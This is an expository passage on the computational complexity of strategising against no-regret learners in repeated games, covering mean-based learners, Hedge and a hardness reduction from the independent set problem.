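In a zero-sum game, the opponent hardly needs to plan. It can compute the learner's current bet and play the option that does best against it, which earns at least v, the value of the game, in every round. No plan can earn more than vT plus the learner's regret bound over T rounds, so this strategy's total is within the regret bound of the best plan's. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, point out that it works against any low-regret learner whose bets the opponent can simulate.

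In other games the opponent has to plan ahead, because accepting a lower payoff now can lead to higher payoffs much later. Deng and colleagues describe the best plan against a mean-based learner as the solution of a control problem. The learner's cumulative payoffs define a point in space, the region containing the point determines the learner's reply, and the opponent's moves shift the point. Deng and colleagues left open how to solve this problem.

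The problem is hard in general. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis proved the first hardness result, for a learner that follows the leader, but it only concerned distinguishing a total payoff of T from one of T − 1. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, then proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan against Hedge whose total payoff is within cT of the best, for some constant c > 0. This holds even when the number of options is a tiny power of T and when the learning rate is as low as T^(−0.99), so that the learner barely moves from one round to the next. The proof turns a travelling-salesman problem in which all distances are 1 or 2 into a game against Hedge.

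In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended this to all mean-based learners whose γ shrinks fast enough, and to opponents that may use mixtures. They start from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two linked (an independent set). In their game, the opponent can "activate" a point and later "harvest" it.

1. Activating a point raises the learner's cumulative payoff for an option tied to that point. Harvesting earns the opponent 1 whenever the learner plays this option, and lowers the option's total again.
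2. For every link, the learner also has an alarm option, whose total rises when the opponent activates either end.
3. If the opponent activates both ends of a link, the alarm overtakes the paying options. The learner plays the alarm, and the harvest earns nothing.

The opponent can therefore gain only from points that form an independent set. In a network of n points, an independent set of s points lets it gain about sT/(6n). Conversely, any plan with a large gain can be used to find a large independent set. It is NP-hard even to distinguish networks with large independent sets from networks with only much smaller ones, so finding a nearly optimal plan is hard too.

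This hardness does little to protect a learner, because it concerns finding the best plan in specially built games, and an opponent can profit without finding it. The two-phase plan in Deng and colleagues' game and the free-then-expensive auction require no search. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's game depends on finely tuned payoffs, and they leave open whether the problem stays hard after small random changes to those payoffs.
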